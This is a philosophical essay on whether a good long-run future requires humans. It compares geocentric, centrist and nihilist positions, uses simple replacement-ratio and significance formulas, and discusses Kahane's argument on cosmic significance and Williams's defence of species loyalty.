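# Does the future need humans? The geocentric, centrist and nihilist positions

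## What the question asks and the three answers to it

Philosophers, scientists and writers on technology disagree about whether the long-run future can be good without human beings. The question is partly ethical, because it depends on what makes a state of the world valuable, and partly one of forecasting, because it also depends on who or what could take over if humans were gone. It became a practical question in the late 1940s, when people began to live with the knowledge that a nuclear war could kill everyone, as the American poet and critic Adam Kirsch recalls in The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*. Artificial intelligence has since added the prospect of a successor, meaning any being or civilisation, biological or artificial, that takes over humanity's role in shaping the future. Some people in the technology industry would welcome one. *Should The Future Be Human?*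 (2024) cites a Business Insider account in which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

Most answers fall into three groups. On the geocentric position, humans are permanently central, and a future without them has little or none of the value that matters. On the centrist position, humans are decisive for a limited period and through what they pass on, but they need not exist forever. On the nihilist position, humans are expendable, and whether they continue makes no difference to how anyone should judge the long-run future. These labels are not standard terms, and "centrist" here does not mean politically moderate. The three positions also differ from Émile Torres's three views of extinction, which sort people by how bad they think extinction would be.

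### One future, three verdicts

Suppose that humans die out in 300 years and that a machine civilisation, which they built, lasts another billion.

On the geocentric view, little or nothing of what mattered continues after year 300, even if the machines prove theorems and fill the galaxy. A centrist's judgment depends on whether the machines took over the knowledge that people had gathered before year 300, and whether they have anything like a mental life. If both are true, the later future may be very little worse for the loss of humans. If humans left behind a swarm of self-copying devices with no inner life, they failed at a job that only they could do. On the nihilist position, the billion years may be splendid or dreadful, but the absence of humans is no reason to judge them worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, comes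 close to this position. If animals and other species have value too, the commenter doubts that the presence or absence of humans affects the long-term future nearly as much as people assume.

The three answers can be compared using the replacement ratio, which is the value of a future without humans divided by the value of a future with them, over a stated span of time. The ratio is near 0 on the geocentric position and 1 on the nihilist one. A centrist cannot say what it is until the handover is over.

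### Two ways to need humans

The need for humans is instrumental when they have to do something, such as preserve knowledge or build a successor. It is constitutive when their presence is itself part of what makes the future good, as players are part of an orchestra.

Kirsch gives an example of each. By his account, transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond the present human body and mind, are calm about humanity disappearing and worry only that it will happen before anyone has invented our successors. This need for humans is instrumental and ends once the successors can manage alone. Humanists, he writes, tend to think that without us things would still happen on Earth but would be pointless, "a show without an audience".

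In the theatre comparison, a show needs an audience, but the audience need not be human. Kirsch observes that transhumanists, who also think a universe without minds would be meaningless, do not require those minds to be human. Anyone who claims a constitutive need for humans in particular has to name something that other minds could not supply.

Instrumental need usually goes with the centrist position and constitutive need with the geocentric one, though not always. If machines could never correct their own errors without human judges, humans would be permanently central for a purely instrumental reason. Someone might also think the machines' billion years good partly because they grew out of human history. Humans would then contribute something constitutive to those years without having to be present during them.

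### Who counts as human

Much of the disagreement is about what "human" means. It can mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. It can also include that species' descendants, whether biological or uploaded (an upload is a working computer copy of the pattern of connections in someone's brain). In its broadest sense, it covers any heir to human values, whatever its body or origin. If the machines in the example are uploads, then humans in the second sense did not die out in year 300.

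Eliezer Yudkowsky, well known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, holds two positions at once. *Unpicking Extinction* summarises him as saying that most of the AI designs he foresees would lead to a universe with much less of what he thinks good in itself. He has also clarified that his view does not depend on preserving biological humans. So he is close to geocentric about human values but centrist about *Homo sapiens*, which matters to the worth of the distant future because it has to pass those values on. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), makes a similar separation. In a passage that appears in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he says that he loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish" and not for being *Homo sapiens*.

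Descent from humans also does not guarantee human values. In *The penalty of Adams*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) quotes with approval the economist Robin Hanson, who calls future human-level AIs literally our descendants and adds that natural selection favours instincts for siding with one's descendants, however strange they are. The biology is doubtful, because selection works on what organisms inherit, mainly genes, and machines would carry none of ours. Hanson therefore needs a looser notion of descent than the one that supports his evolutionary point. Even if he has one, what selection favours is not necessarily good. A machine that humans built might care about nothing that humans care about, while beings from another star might share a fair number of human values.

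### The impersonal standpoint

Judging from the impersonal standpoint means giving no extra weight to one's own time, group or species. A pain in the year 2300 counts as much as a pain today, and if a machine really feels pain, its pain counts as much as a person's.

People often explain the appeal of this standpoint by analogy with astronomy, and the label "geocentric" alludes to the same analogy. *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, a short online post, likens the human-centred viewpoint to Earth-centred coordinates. In its view, we care about human flourishing as we care about how the night sky looks from where we are, but in both cases a viewpoint that does not start from ourselves eventually proves more productive and applies more widely. In an interview that *Copernicus Returns* quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao speaks of a "cognitive version of the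 Copernican revolution", in which human intelligence turns out not to be the centre of the universe.

The comparison is a fairly weak argument, so the geocentric position's name should not count against it. Astronomers gave up the Earth-centred system because a Sun-centred one explained the planets' motions better, and observations play no such role in ethics. Astronomers also still use Earth-centred coordinates to point telescopes, so even someone who accepts the comparison can think a human-centred frame is right for some purposes. Tao's remark is about intelligence. The existence of other kinds of mind with other strengths does not show that those minds have value, or that human lives have less.

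An impersonal judge need not be hostile to humans either. The online post on AI safety proposes that advanced AI systems should consider the interests of all sentient beings, and gives a reason they might keep doing so. Any being that relies on belonging to a smaller privileged group risks losing its place when the criteria change, so each has a motive to support the widest rule, which would also cover humans. Its author concedes that the machines may not be sentient. The argument also works only while the sentient ones keep some influence over the others.

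In philosophy, "nihilist" often means a person who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist position on humans is the much narrower view that humans are expendable. If a billion years of machines are worth as much as a billion years with humans, the replacement ratio is 1, whereas if nothing has any value, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A person can even agree with an essay from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that conscious life is the source of all mattering, and still regard humans as expendable. On the essay's view, a universe of exploding stars that nobody experiences has no value, but this leaves open which conscious beings have to do the experiencing.

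People who welcome human extinction are not nihilists in this sense either. The antinatalist philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is a harm. In lines that Kirsch quotes, Benatar looks forward to a time when things will be as they should be because there are no people. If human absence is an improvement, it makes a difference, and Benatar's view falls outside all three positions.

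### How far ahead to count

The time horizon is the period over which someone counts consequences or value. Writers on this subject switch between very different horizons, sometimes within a sentence. Ord put the chance that humanity destroys itself in the next 100 years at about one in six, and also wrote that trillions of years lie ahead. Holden Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that this century could determine the future of the whole galaxy for tens of billions of years. His claim is typical of the centrist position in that decisions made over a short period have effects over a very long one.

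Some arithmetic on the running example shows how much hangs on the choice. Compare it with a future in which humans live beside the machines for the whole billion years. Let every year with humans in it be worth 1 and every machine-only year be worth *v*. For a horizon of *T* years, longer than 300 and no longer than the billion, the replacement ratio is

*R* = (300 + *v* × (*T* − 300)) / *T*

*R* is exactly 1 for any horizon up to 300 years, because humans are alive in both futures. As *T* grows beyond that, the 300 human years make up a smaller share of it and *R* approaches *v*. The last column of the table gives *R* for a strict geocentric judge, who sets *v* at 0.

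| Time horizon | Length | Basis of the figure | *R* when *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generation | 25 to 30 years | Usual demographic convention | 1 |
| A century | 100 years | Period of Ord's one-in-six estimate, in The American Scholar | 1 |
| Usual lifetime of a mammal species | About 1 million years | Round estimate from the fossil record | 0.0003 |
| Earth's remaining habitability | About 1 billion years | Round estimate from the slow brightening of the Sun | 0.0000003 |
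| The last stars | Trillions of years, perhaps 100 trillion | Ord's "trillions", in The American Scholar; the upper figure is a common astronomical estimate | 0.0000003 (both futures have already ended) |

A nihilist sets *v* to 1 and gets *R* = 1 on every row. A centrist thinks humans decide *v* during their 300 years. All three positions agree on the top two rows, so someone planning for her grandchildren can care only about human beings and have no view on what the distant future needs.

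The same person may also change her answer from row to row without contradicting herself. Over a century, extinction means the death of people who are alive now or soon will be, which is reason enough to dread it. Over a million years, it becomes odd to insist on keeping *Homo sapiens* in particular. The species is about 200,000 years old, according to The American Scholar, and by the end of that row it would have outlived the usual mammal species and probably changed a great deal, through evolution or its own intervention. Over a billion years, the answer depends almost entirely on *v*. In the row for the last stars, even the machines' billion years fill only about 0.001% of a 100-trillion-year span, so whether anyone lasts may matter more than who is there.

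The formula assumes that value adds up year by year, so someone who judges a history as a whole, by its shape or by how it ends, will reject it. The lower rows also face a political objection. A discussion of Karnofsky's ideas in a Common Dreams article (2021) takes up Torres's warning that a long enough view can make every present problem short of extinction seem almost negligible, and can excuse almost anything that improves the odds of survival. The warning means that choosing a row is already a moral choice, which a writer ought to defend, though it does not show that the distant future has no value.

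The answer can differ by place as well as by time. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing Earth life, and giving the rest of the cosmos to whatever produces the most moral value. Humans would have no special claim to other planets.

### Two published classifications

In *The Artilect War* (2008), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a person. Cosmists want to build them. Terrans oppose it, mainly because artilects might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. A third camp wants to become artilects by adding artificial components to human brains. De Garis's paper calls them "Cyborgs", and the web page *Hugo de Garis on AI* uses "Cyborgists". Finney (1997), in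 *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, had already reported the terms "Cosmist" and "Terran" from a Wired interview. In that account the Cosmists leave an Earth dominated by Terrans, a division similar to Baum and Owe's.

De Garis sorts people by what they want to build, and his camps match the three positions only loosely. A Terran may be geocentric, but may also think artilects would lead magnificent lives and still refuse to risk billions of living people to build them. The Cosmists, who see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being, are centrists, because on their view humans are needed until that higher form exists. De Garis usually ended his talks with a vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk, and says the audience split between 60/40 and 40/60. The voters had chosen to attend a lecture on artilects and had just heard it, so the votes are weak evidence of what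 the general public thinks.

Kirsch, who also sets out this division in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), divides people who accept a world without us into two groups. Anthropocene antihumanists are revolted by what humans have done to nature and welcome the end of human dominance, and in some cases the end of the species. Transhumanists expect new forms of intelligent life to take over. In The Atlantic, Kirsch writes that the two groups' futures are opposites in most ways, but that we have disappeared from both, "and rightfully so". He thinks the main difference is that antihumanists believe the universe can be meaningful without any consciousness in it and transhumanists do not. Charles Rubin points out in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, his review of the book in The New Atlantis, that he had already called the two visions sides of the same coin in 1994. He also finds it unclear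 whether all the antihumanists want literal extinction or only the collapse of present-day culture.

Neither scheme has an obvious place for the nihilist position. A four-part scheme in the Christian magazine Comment comes closer. It lists antihumanism, transhumanism, Christian humanism and a post-humanism in which humans are one node in a larger network of beings, with no claim to a central place.

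Ćirković objects that Kirsch wrongly treats transhumanism and antihumanism as symmetrical. He argues that a new form of life does not have to extinguish the older ones, since bacteria and other simple cells survived the arrival of complex cells and even gained new habitats from it. He adds that most living transhumanists do not regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. Even a future without the human form could retain human values, whereas extinction ends all further choice. He pictures a triangle in which ordinary humanism and transhumanism are close together and antihumanism is far from both.

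The biological examples prove only that replacement is not inevitable. They don't show how often the older form survives, and human evolution is a less comfortable example, since several human species were alive 100,000 years ago and only one remains, though researchers still argue about why. Ćirković's point about values is stronger, but it counts against Kirsch's argument only if both mean the same thing by "us". Kirsch's symmetry holds if "us" means *Homo sapiens*, because a transhumanist future in which everyone has upgraded or uploaded has no more of us in it than the antihumanist one. The symmetry fails if "us" means the heirs to human values, because the transhumanist hopes to leave such heirs and the antihumanist who wants extinction does not.

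## Kahane's argument that humanity matters most if it is alone

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that humanity's importance depends on whether anyone else is out there, not on the size of the universe. If nobody is, humans may be the most important thing in the universe. Writers from Pascal to Bertrand Russell, by contrast, have felt that nothing on one small planet can matter much beside something as vast as the observable universe, which contains around 300 sextillion stars. Whether Kahane's argument supports the geocentric position again depends largely on who "we" are.

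### From value to significance

Kahane distinguishes significance from value. To be significant, a thing must have or bring about enough value to make a real difference, and so deserve attention and concern. How much attention it deserves depends on what else we are considering. A stain on a suit is a small misfortune on an ordinary day but not worth a thought beside a terrible accident, even though the stain is the same. In a follow-up paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021), Kahane gives the example of the playwright Ben Jonson, who would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had been no greater.

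Cosmic significance is how much something matters when one takes into account everything of value in the universe. Someone who takes up the cosmic standpoint knows about everything on Earth, including minor pains, and everything elsewhere. The concept doesn't require the universe to have opinions or a distant observer to be looking at us.

Given these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A thing's cosmic significance depends on how much difference it makes to the total value in the universe, compared with other things.
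2. Size and location do not change the value that a thing has in itself.
3. Conscious life on Earth has value, whether good or bad.
4. Lifeless matter and empty space have no value, or too little to compete with that of conscious beings.
5. So if there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth accounts for all or nearly all the value in the universe, and nothing else is as significant.
6. Intelligence, and what it makes possible, gives humans much more value than other life on Earth.
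7. So if there is no life elsewhere, humans collectively are the most significant thing in the universe.

The premise about size is the easiest to defend, because a pain hurts just as much in an infinite universe as in a small one. Kahane explains that size still impresses people because things usually lose importance as the context widens. An accident that fills pages of a local newspaper gets a footnote in the history of the county and no mention in the history of the country. But it loses importance because the country contains so many other events that matter, whereas nearly all of the universe contains none. Iskra Fileva, who wrote the University of Colorado Boulder essay on conscious life, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary speech. Saying that something matters less than we thought normally implies that something else matters more, and empty space contains nothing that matters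 more.

The premise about lifeless matter needs more argument. Some people think the Grand Canyon is valuable in itself, whether or not anyone sees it. Kahane replies that the canyons of Mars would then be valuable too, along with probably trillions of others, and that together they could outweigh all conscious life. He finds this absurd. If God had to choose between a universe of splendid canyons with nobody in it and a flat, dull one with sentient life, Kahane thinks God should obviously choose the one with life. So either canyons are valuable only to those who contemplate them, or their value is of such a low grade that no amount of it outweighs a conscious being's. This argument relies on intuition, though most people probably share it.

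Humans could be significant without being good. If they were alone and turned the Earth into hell, they would make the universe as a whole bad, but they would be no less significant.

### Williams and the missing test

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) argues in *The Human Prejudice* that there is no cosmic scale of importance on which humanity could rank high or low. Renaissance admirers of mankind thought that human excellence mattered on such a scale, and Luther thought the same of human wickedness. Russell, lamenting the tiny Earth and the pitiless expanses around it, seemed to rank humanity very low on it. Williams thinks that people who find human life absurd because the universe is so big have confused failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no test. He regards the idea of absolute importance as a leftover from a religious picture of the world. Without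 it, he argues, human activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view. His defence of partiality towards humans starts from the same thought.

Kahane answers that Williams confuses where value comes from with how widely we look when we compare values. If science leaves no room for objective value, it would leave none even in a universe the size of a matchbox, so worry about the size of the universe must be about something other than whether objective value exists. A person who believes that all value comes from human attitudes can still compare values at any distance. They can agree that the agony of a dying prehistoric mammal was bad, although it happened millions of years before human attitudes existed, and they can also ask what matters most in the whole universe.

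This answers the objection that the question makes no sense without objective value, but it does not answer all of Williams's objections. He also says that we cannot grasp the idea that it is simply better for one sort of animal to flourish than another, and he suspects that the impartial observer of utilitarian ethics, who takes in all suffering equally, is the cosmic point of view in a new form. Kahane needs impartial comparisons of this kind and says that we make them all the time. Williams could accept this and add that we make them as human beings, using human values, so it would not be surprising if humans came out well. Kahane's argument therefore shows people who already accept the impersonal standpoint that the question has an answer, but it gives others little reason to accept that standpoint.

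### Humanity's share

In simple cases, Kahane says, we can think of importance as a fixed amount divided among the contributors in proportion to the difference each makes to the total. Suppose that there are *N* other civilisations and that each has the same value as ours. Humanity's share is then

*S* = 1 / (*N* + 1)

If *N* is 0, the share is 1. With nine other civilisations it is 0.1, and with a million it is about 0.000001. Human lives are equally good in all three cases. Kahane assumes that if others exist, very many do, so he expects the share to be either 1 or close to 0. A perfect God of infinite value would also reduce it to nothing. He therefore rejects the common belief that humans can be cosmically important only if God exists, and thinks that God's existence would make them cosmically unimportant.

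The same reasoning applies to individuals. More than seven billion people were alive when Kahane wrote, so even if humanity holds all the value in the universe, each person's share is tiny. Kahane accepts this and concludes that "insignificance is other people".

The formula can fail when values are negative. If our civilisation is worth 1 and the only other one is worth −1, the total is zero and neither civilisation's share is defined, though both matter. One would have to ignore the signs, or ask how different the total would have been without each civilisation.

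Time is a bigger complication. Suppose no other civilisation exists today and humans die out within a million years. A new civilisation with the same total value as ours arises somewhere in the universe 100 million years from now, and another every 100 million years after that.

| Time horizon | Later civilisations | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0 | 1 |
| 1 billion years | 10 | About 0.09 |
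| 100 trillion years | 1 million | About 0.000001 |

Anyone who searched the universe during humanity's lifetime would find only us, but by the time the last stars go out we would be one civilisation among a million. Kahane defines the cosmic scale as covering all of space and time, so by his definition the bottom row is the one that matters. "Alone" therefore has to mean that nobody else ever exists. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Kahane quotes in support, does include the word "ever" in his version of the thought.

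Astronomers cannot establish by searching that humanity is alone. In 2013 Kahane could point to the lack of any evidence for life beyond Earth, but telescopes show distant places as they were long ago and cannot show what will evolve there. He also mentions that the universe may be infinite. If it is, and if the conditions for life recur throughout it, there are infinitely many civilisations and ours has no measurable share.

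One can also question why humanity's share of the total value should matter so much. Suppose humanity's remaining future is worth *V*. Extinction destroys *V* whether there are nine other civilisations or none, because the others cannot live our lives for us. Anyone who simply adds up value should therefore try equally hard to prevent extinction in both cases. Kahane writes that if we are not alone, it would make little difference whether we continue to exist, but this is true only in proportion to the total.

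Kahane can reply that the loss is not the same, because he thinks rarity adds value. The only surviving statue of its kind is worth more than one of many, and he argues that conscious life is likewise more precious if it exists only here. Extinction would then destroy more than *V* if we are alone. This argument is stronger for statues than for lives, because a rare statue can show viewers something they could not see anywhere else, whereas a happy life is no happier if conscious life exists nowhere else.

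A large share is also compatible with a very poor universe. If the only conscious being anywhere were a snail, its share would be 1. Kahane says that even a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious there, and he may be right, but hardly anyone would prefer that universe to one with ten flourishing civilisations. Someone who wants the universe to go well should hope that other good civilisations exist, even though they would make ours less significant.

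### When the universe seemed full

For much of history, educated people thought that *N* was enormous. *The end of the world* (2019), by the historian Thomas Moynihan in The Conversation, describes a widespread assumption that other planets had inhabitants much like us. In 1750 a British astronomer wrote that the destruction of a world like ours might matter no more in the universe than births and deaths do on Earth. He estimated that there were at least 170 million worlds within view, and found the idea cheerful.

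Others expected replacements to come later instead of living elsewhere. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked the French philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct, he said yes, but that they would evolve again after several million years. In an interview, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities of all*, Moynihan says that many pre-Christian writers also expected humanity to return, though they spoke of its role in creation with indifference. People who expected humans to return could therefore be unconcerned about extinction without having a low opinion of humanity.

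This confidence faded from the late eighteenth century. Geologists realised that the Earth had not always had life on it, and evidence grew that many species had died out. Moynihan argues that people began to care about the long-term future in the modern way only once they saw that the things they valued might exist nowhere else.

The history fits Kahane's account fairly well. As people changed their view of what else the universe contained, they also changed their view of how much the loss of Earth would matter, without first having to change their minds about whether human lives were good. The history does not show which estimate of *N* is right. Moynihan calls it misguided to assume that something like us would re-evolve, but biologists have only one planet's history as evidence.

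### Whether the worry is really about power

The philosopher Nick Hughes thinks Kahane has misunderstood what troubles people. In *Do we matter in the cosmos?* (2017), he points out that the writers who complain of insignificance dwell on how small and brief we are, and that none of those he quotes mentions other civilisations. He himself feels just as unimportant when he imagines a barren universe as when he imagines one full of life, and if anything more so.

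Hughes suggests that we are insignificant because we lack causal power. A body of warm, moist air can be significant because it turns a storm into a hurricane, even if the hurricane reaches only uninhabited land and leaves nobody better or worse off. By this standard, we are insignificant whether or not we are alone in the universe, since we can influence almost none of it. Hughes doubts that we would still feel small if we could steer distant stars and galaxies.

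Hughes's survey of writers is incomplete. The astronomer of 1750 thought the loss of a world trivial against a background of countless other worlds, which is the connection Hughes says he has not found. Hughes may still be right about most people. But his case is mainly about the source of a feeling, and even if Kahane is wrong about the feeling, he could be right about what makes humanity important. In The Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, Hughes allows that humanity may be significant in terms of value even on the largest scale. He also doesn't think our weakness is a reason for despair, since power is useful only for getting other things, and most of what people care about is on Earth.

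David Benatar, the antinatalist, makes a similar objection about importance itself. He holds that a thing can be important on a given scale only if it considerably affects how things go at that scale. Kahane replied to both critics in a 2021 paper, arguing that causal impact is neither necessary nor sufficient for importance. A supernova has a far greater physical effect than any human being, but it is unimportant if it makes no difference to value. A part can also change the value of a whole without acting on the rest of it. If a museum has only one painting, the worth of its collection depends on the room where the painting hangs, though the painting does nothing to the other rooms.

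The two sides partly mean different things by "significant". Kahane's sense is more useful for judging whether a future without humans would be worse, because a change that makes nothing better or worse cannot affect the answer. Power still matters indirectly. Kahane grants that humans with greater causal powers could make a bigger difference to value, and so be more significant than they already are.

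Some more recent critics object to the wish to be significant. The Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka (2025), in *重要な存在であることは人生に意味を与えるか* ("Does being important give meaning to life?"), discusses Joshua Glasgow's 2024 book *The Significance Impulse*. Glasgow thinks that humanity is important, but only slightly, because it could have been much greater, with deeper love and finer sensibilities. This standard is harsh, since almost anything looks minor beside the best thing one can imagine. Kahane instead compares humans with what actually exists. Morioka objects that importance need not involve comparison at all. He holds that a person's being alive here and now can be important in itself, whatever else exists in the galaxy.

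### Life on Earth, or humans in particular

Benatar also objects that if humans have immense cosmic significance because the rest of the universe is lifeless, then toads have an impressive amount of it too. Kahane accepts this. He suggests holding a toad and considering that there may be nothing remotely like it beyond the Earth. His answer is consistent, but it also shows that the first part of the argument has little to do with humans, since the universe would still contain something that mattered if humans died out and toads survived.

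Kahane's argument applies to humans only through the premise that intelligence brings much greater value. He notes that people support this premise in different ways, for instance by pointing to our capacity for thought, love or rational agency. Even most of those who think that only sentience matters believe that intelligence gives humans a greater capacity for well-being. Aliens could have these qualities too, as could a species that evolves on Earth after us, or machines if they can be conscious. Kahane himself says that it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they be human, and that others might have been just as good or much better. He adds that now that we are here, we are not at all easy to replace if life is rare.

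Being hard to replace now is different from being irreplaceable. In the later paper, Kahane allows two ways of measuring the difference something makes. One can count the value it contributes to the actual world, or ask how much value would be missing if it had never existed. The results can differ greatly. Suppose that humans, by occupying the Earth, prevent another intelligent species from evolving there, and that this species would have achieved just as much. Humans then account for all the intelligent life in the universe, yet over a long enough period no value would have been lost without them. Kahane acknowledges that the two measures agree only if the universe would otherwise have contained nothing of value. Diderot would have denied that a universe without humans would be so empty, and nobody yet knows whether he was wrong.

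According to Morioka, Glasgow makes a related point about individuals. If Newton had not discovered calculus, Leibniz or someone else would have, and the world would have benefited all the same. The point applies to a species only if another could make the same contribution. If there is no other intelligent life and none on the way, the loss of humanity could be permanent, and Kahane is right that this would give our efforts to avoid disaster a cosmic urgency. Once an equally good successor exists, the same reasoning supports protecting the successor as much as protecting us. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane also cites as an ally, wrote that if there are no rational beings elsewhere, whether the universe's existence will have been good may depend on "us and our successors".

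Kahane's argument therefore fits the centrist position better than the geocentric one. Over a long horizon, the replacement ratio is close to 0 if nobody follows us and close to 1 if our successors' lives are as good as ours. Anyone who would still choose humans over such successors needs a reason that does not depend on how much value each would add to the universe.

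## Williams's argument for siding with one's own species

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that humans have a reason to choose their own species over equally good successors simply because it is their own, regardless of how much value either would add. He denies that there is a cosmic scale of importance, so people who favour humans need not claim that humans rank high on it, only that humans matter more to them. Critics call this preference speciesism and regard it as a prejudice like racism or sexism. Describing a lecture version of the essay, Williams said that the critics were the ones trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

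### From the burning building to loyalty

Williams says that when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking what they are like. Similarly, people have human rights simply because they are human.

Peter Singer thinks we should consider each individual's characteristics rather than its species. On this view, often called personism, killing a person is especially serious because persons are self-aware, rational or able to run their own lives. Williams asks why these characteristics are morally relevant if being human is not. If it is because we value them, we value human beings too. If it is because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument relies on the cosmic scale again.

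His argument can be set out as follows:

1. There is no point of view outside all valuing creatures from which humans matter or fail to matter.
2. People therefore have to decide what to do by values that come out of human life. Their concern for animals is one of these.
3. Membership of a group can itself be a reason to side with that group. (Opponents reject this step.)
4. Humanity is such a group, and people already treat "she's a human being" as a reason.
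5. So people can have reason to side with humans, even against beings who are wiser or better.

The first two steps of Williams's argument support favouring humans less than they seem to. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, observes that a person can also judge from the human point of view that humans are not more important than other creatures. Singer, who is human and uses human values, reaches the opposite conclusion from Williams. Denying the cosmic scale removes an objection to favouring humans, but only the third step gives a reason to favour them.

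Williams also attacks the alternative, which is to correct our biases by the standard of the utilitarians' impartial observer. He says that anyone who really took in all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied in 2009 that the observer would also take in pleasures and satisfactions, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to want the planet gone. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Christopher Grau, 2016) defends Williams by recalling the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau suggests that a sane and decent observer might find the suffering unbearable however much joy came with it.

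Even if that is right, it is a point about how much a mind can bear to feel, and impartial judgment may not require feeling it all. A health official can work out which of two vaccines will prevent more deaths without feeling every death.

### The aliens who know better

Williams tests the idea of loyalty by imagining several kinds of alien visitors. Some are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live closely with us. Others are pleasant to look at and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. The last aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and they know our history. They conclude that our prejudices cannot be reformed, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone.

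Humans would then divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already use this concept all the time but rarely notice, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species. The collaborators would appeal to principles that any rational being could share. They need not agree that humans should go. But if they hesitated, Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that, by their own standards, they weren't showing another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

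Singer replied that it was fanciful to suppose a fair-minded judge could ever find no alternative to removing us. But if there really were none, he said, we should reject the tribal instinct and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, in a chapter on what we would owe to enhanced beings, said that self-interest could justify resistance even when it was morally wrong. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams had asked whether a believer in universal principles could find a *moral* reason to resist.

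There is a reason to resist the wise aliens that does not depend on species loyalty, though neither Singer nor Savulescu gives it. Someone can hold that all persons, of whatever species, have a right not to be killed for the general good. The aliens would violate that right, and a human resister could say so in terms the aliens might accept. Williams's case is much harder for utilitarians than for people who believe in rights, so it does not show that only species loyalty can justify resistance.

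Loyalty is easier to isolate in a case where nobody kills or sterilises anyone. Suppose beings who are kinder, wiser and happier than humans offer to take over the Earth, and the people alive must vote on whether to stop having children and leave it to them. No one's rights are at stake. An impartial judge who expects the newcomers to have better lives would vote to accept. Anyone who would vote no without thinking humans are better is relying on something like Williams's third step.

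### Whether the same reasoning excuses racism

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer describes bias towards our own species as parallel in important respects to the biases behind racism and sexism. He proposes giving equal consideration to the interests of every being that has them. The parallel is most damaging to the third step, because if "she's one of us" is a reason when "us" means humans, a white supremacist can say that it is also a reason when "us" means white people.

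Williams gives two answers. The first is about how prejudices have worked in practice. Few racists, he says, have thought that "he's black" was enough of a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character that served to keep them in power. People who care about humans as such don't usually rely on such claims. Savulescu replied that this is an accident of history. A racist could stop making claims about intelligence and simply prefer his own race, just as Williams simply prefers his own species. Grau says in Williams's defence that he was describing actual prejudices, not every possible one. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's objection, since we would not excuse a landlord who turned away black tenants just because he told no lies about them.

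Williams's second answer to the charge of racism is better. The victims of racism can speak for themselves and demand a justification. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already mistaken, because they have as much say in the matter as he does. With animals, Williams says, that is the only question there can be, since no animal can argue back. This is a real difference between racism and favouring humans over cattle. It disappears when the outsiders are intelligent aliens or machines, and Williams himself says that a person who saw only a question of how to treat such visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. So his best answer to the charge of racism can defend how we treat animals on farms and in laboratories, but not a choice to favour humans over their successors.

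Williams does not claim that all group loyalty is good. He mentions the lies, coercion and violence that often go with it, and admits that opponents of speciesism are quite often right about particular policies towards animals. Loyalty can be a reason for acting without justifying everything done in its name. He does not provide a test for telling acceptable loyalties from unacceptable ones.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) consider the philosopher John Cottingham's proposal that partiality is justified if it has a place in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. Love of family passes this test, but racial partiality fails because people have more chance to flourish in societies that give it up. But Pugh and colleagues point out that the proposal would make racism acceptable in any society where it happened to help people flourish.

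They prefer to ground partiality in a relationship that is valuable in itself. Humans share with one another, and with nobody else, the history in which our distinctive capacities developed. But a race or a nation can also claim a shared history, and some philosophers defend partiality to compatriots on those grounds. Appealing to history alone therefore does not rule out racism, and the objection to the racist has to rest on how he treats others out of loyalty to his race, such as by denying them jobs, votes or safety.

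### How much loyalty can justify

Savulescu tested the burning building case by filling the building with permanently unconscious humans. Far fewer people feel that we should then send every fire engine, which suggests that in the original case we were responding to persons rather than to members of a species. Pugh and colleagues add two cases in which there is time to save only one individual. They think we must save a benevolent alien who is fully a person over a permanently unconscious human, but they allow that we may save a human person over an alien person.

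On their account, loyalty to humans is a tiebreaker. It applies only after we have met our stricter duties to all persons, and it justifies doing slightly more for humans than for others. This is much weaker and much easier to defend than Williams's version, in which loyalty might still justify siding with humans against aliens who have the better case. Most people think a man may save his drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers, but they don't think he may push the strangers into the water.

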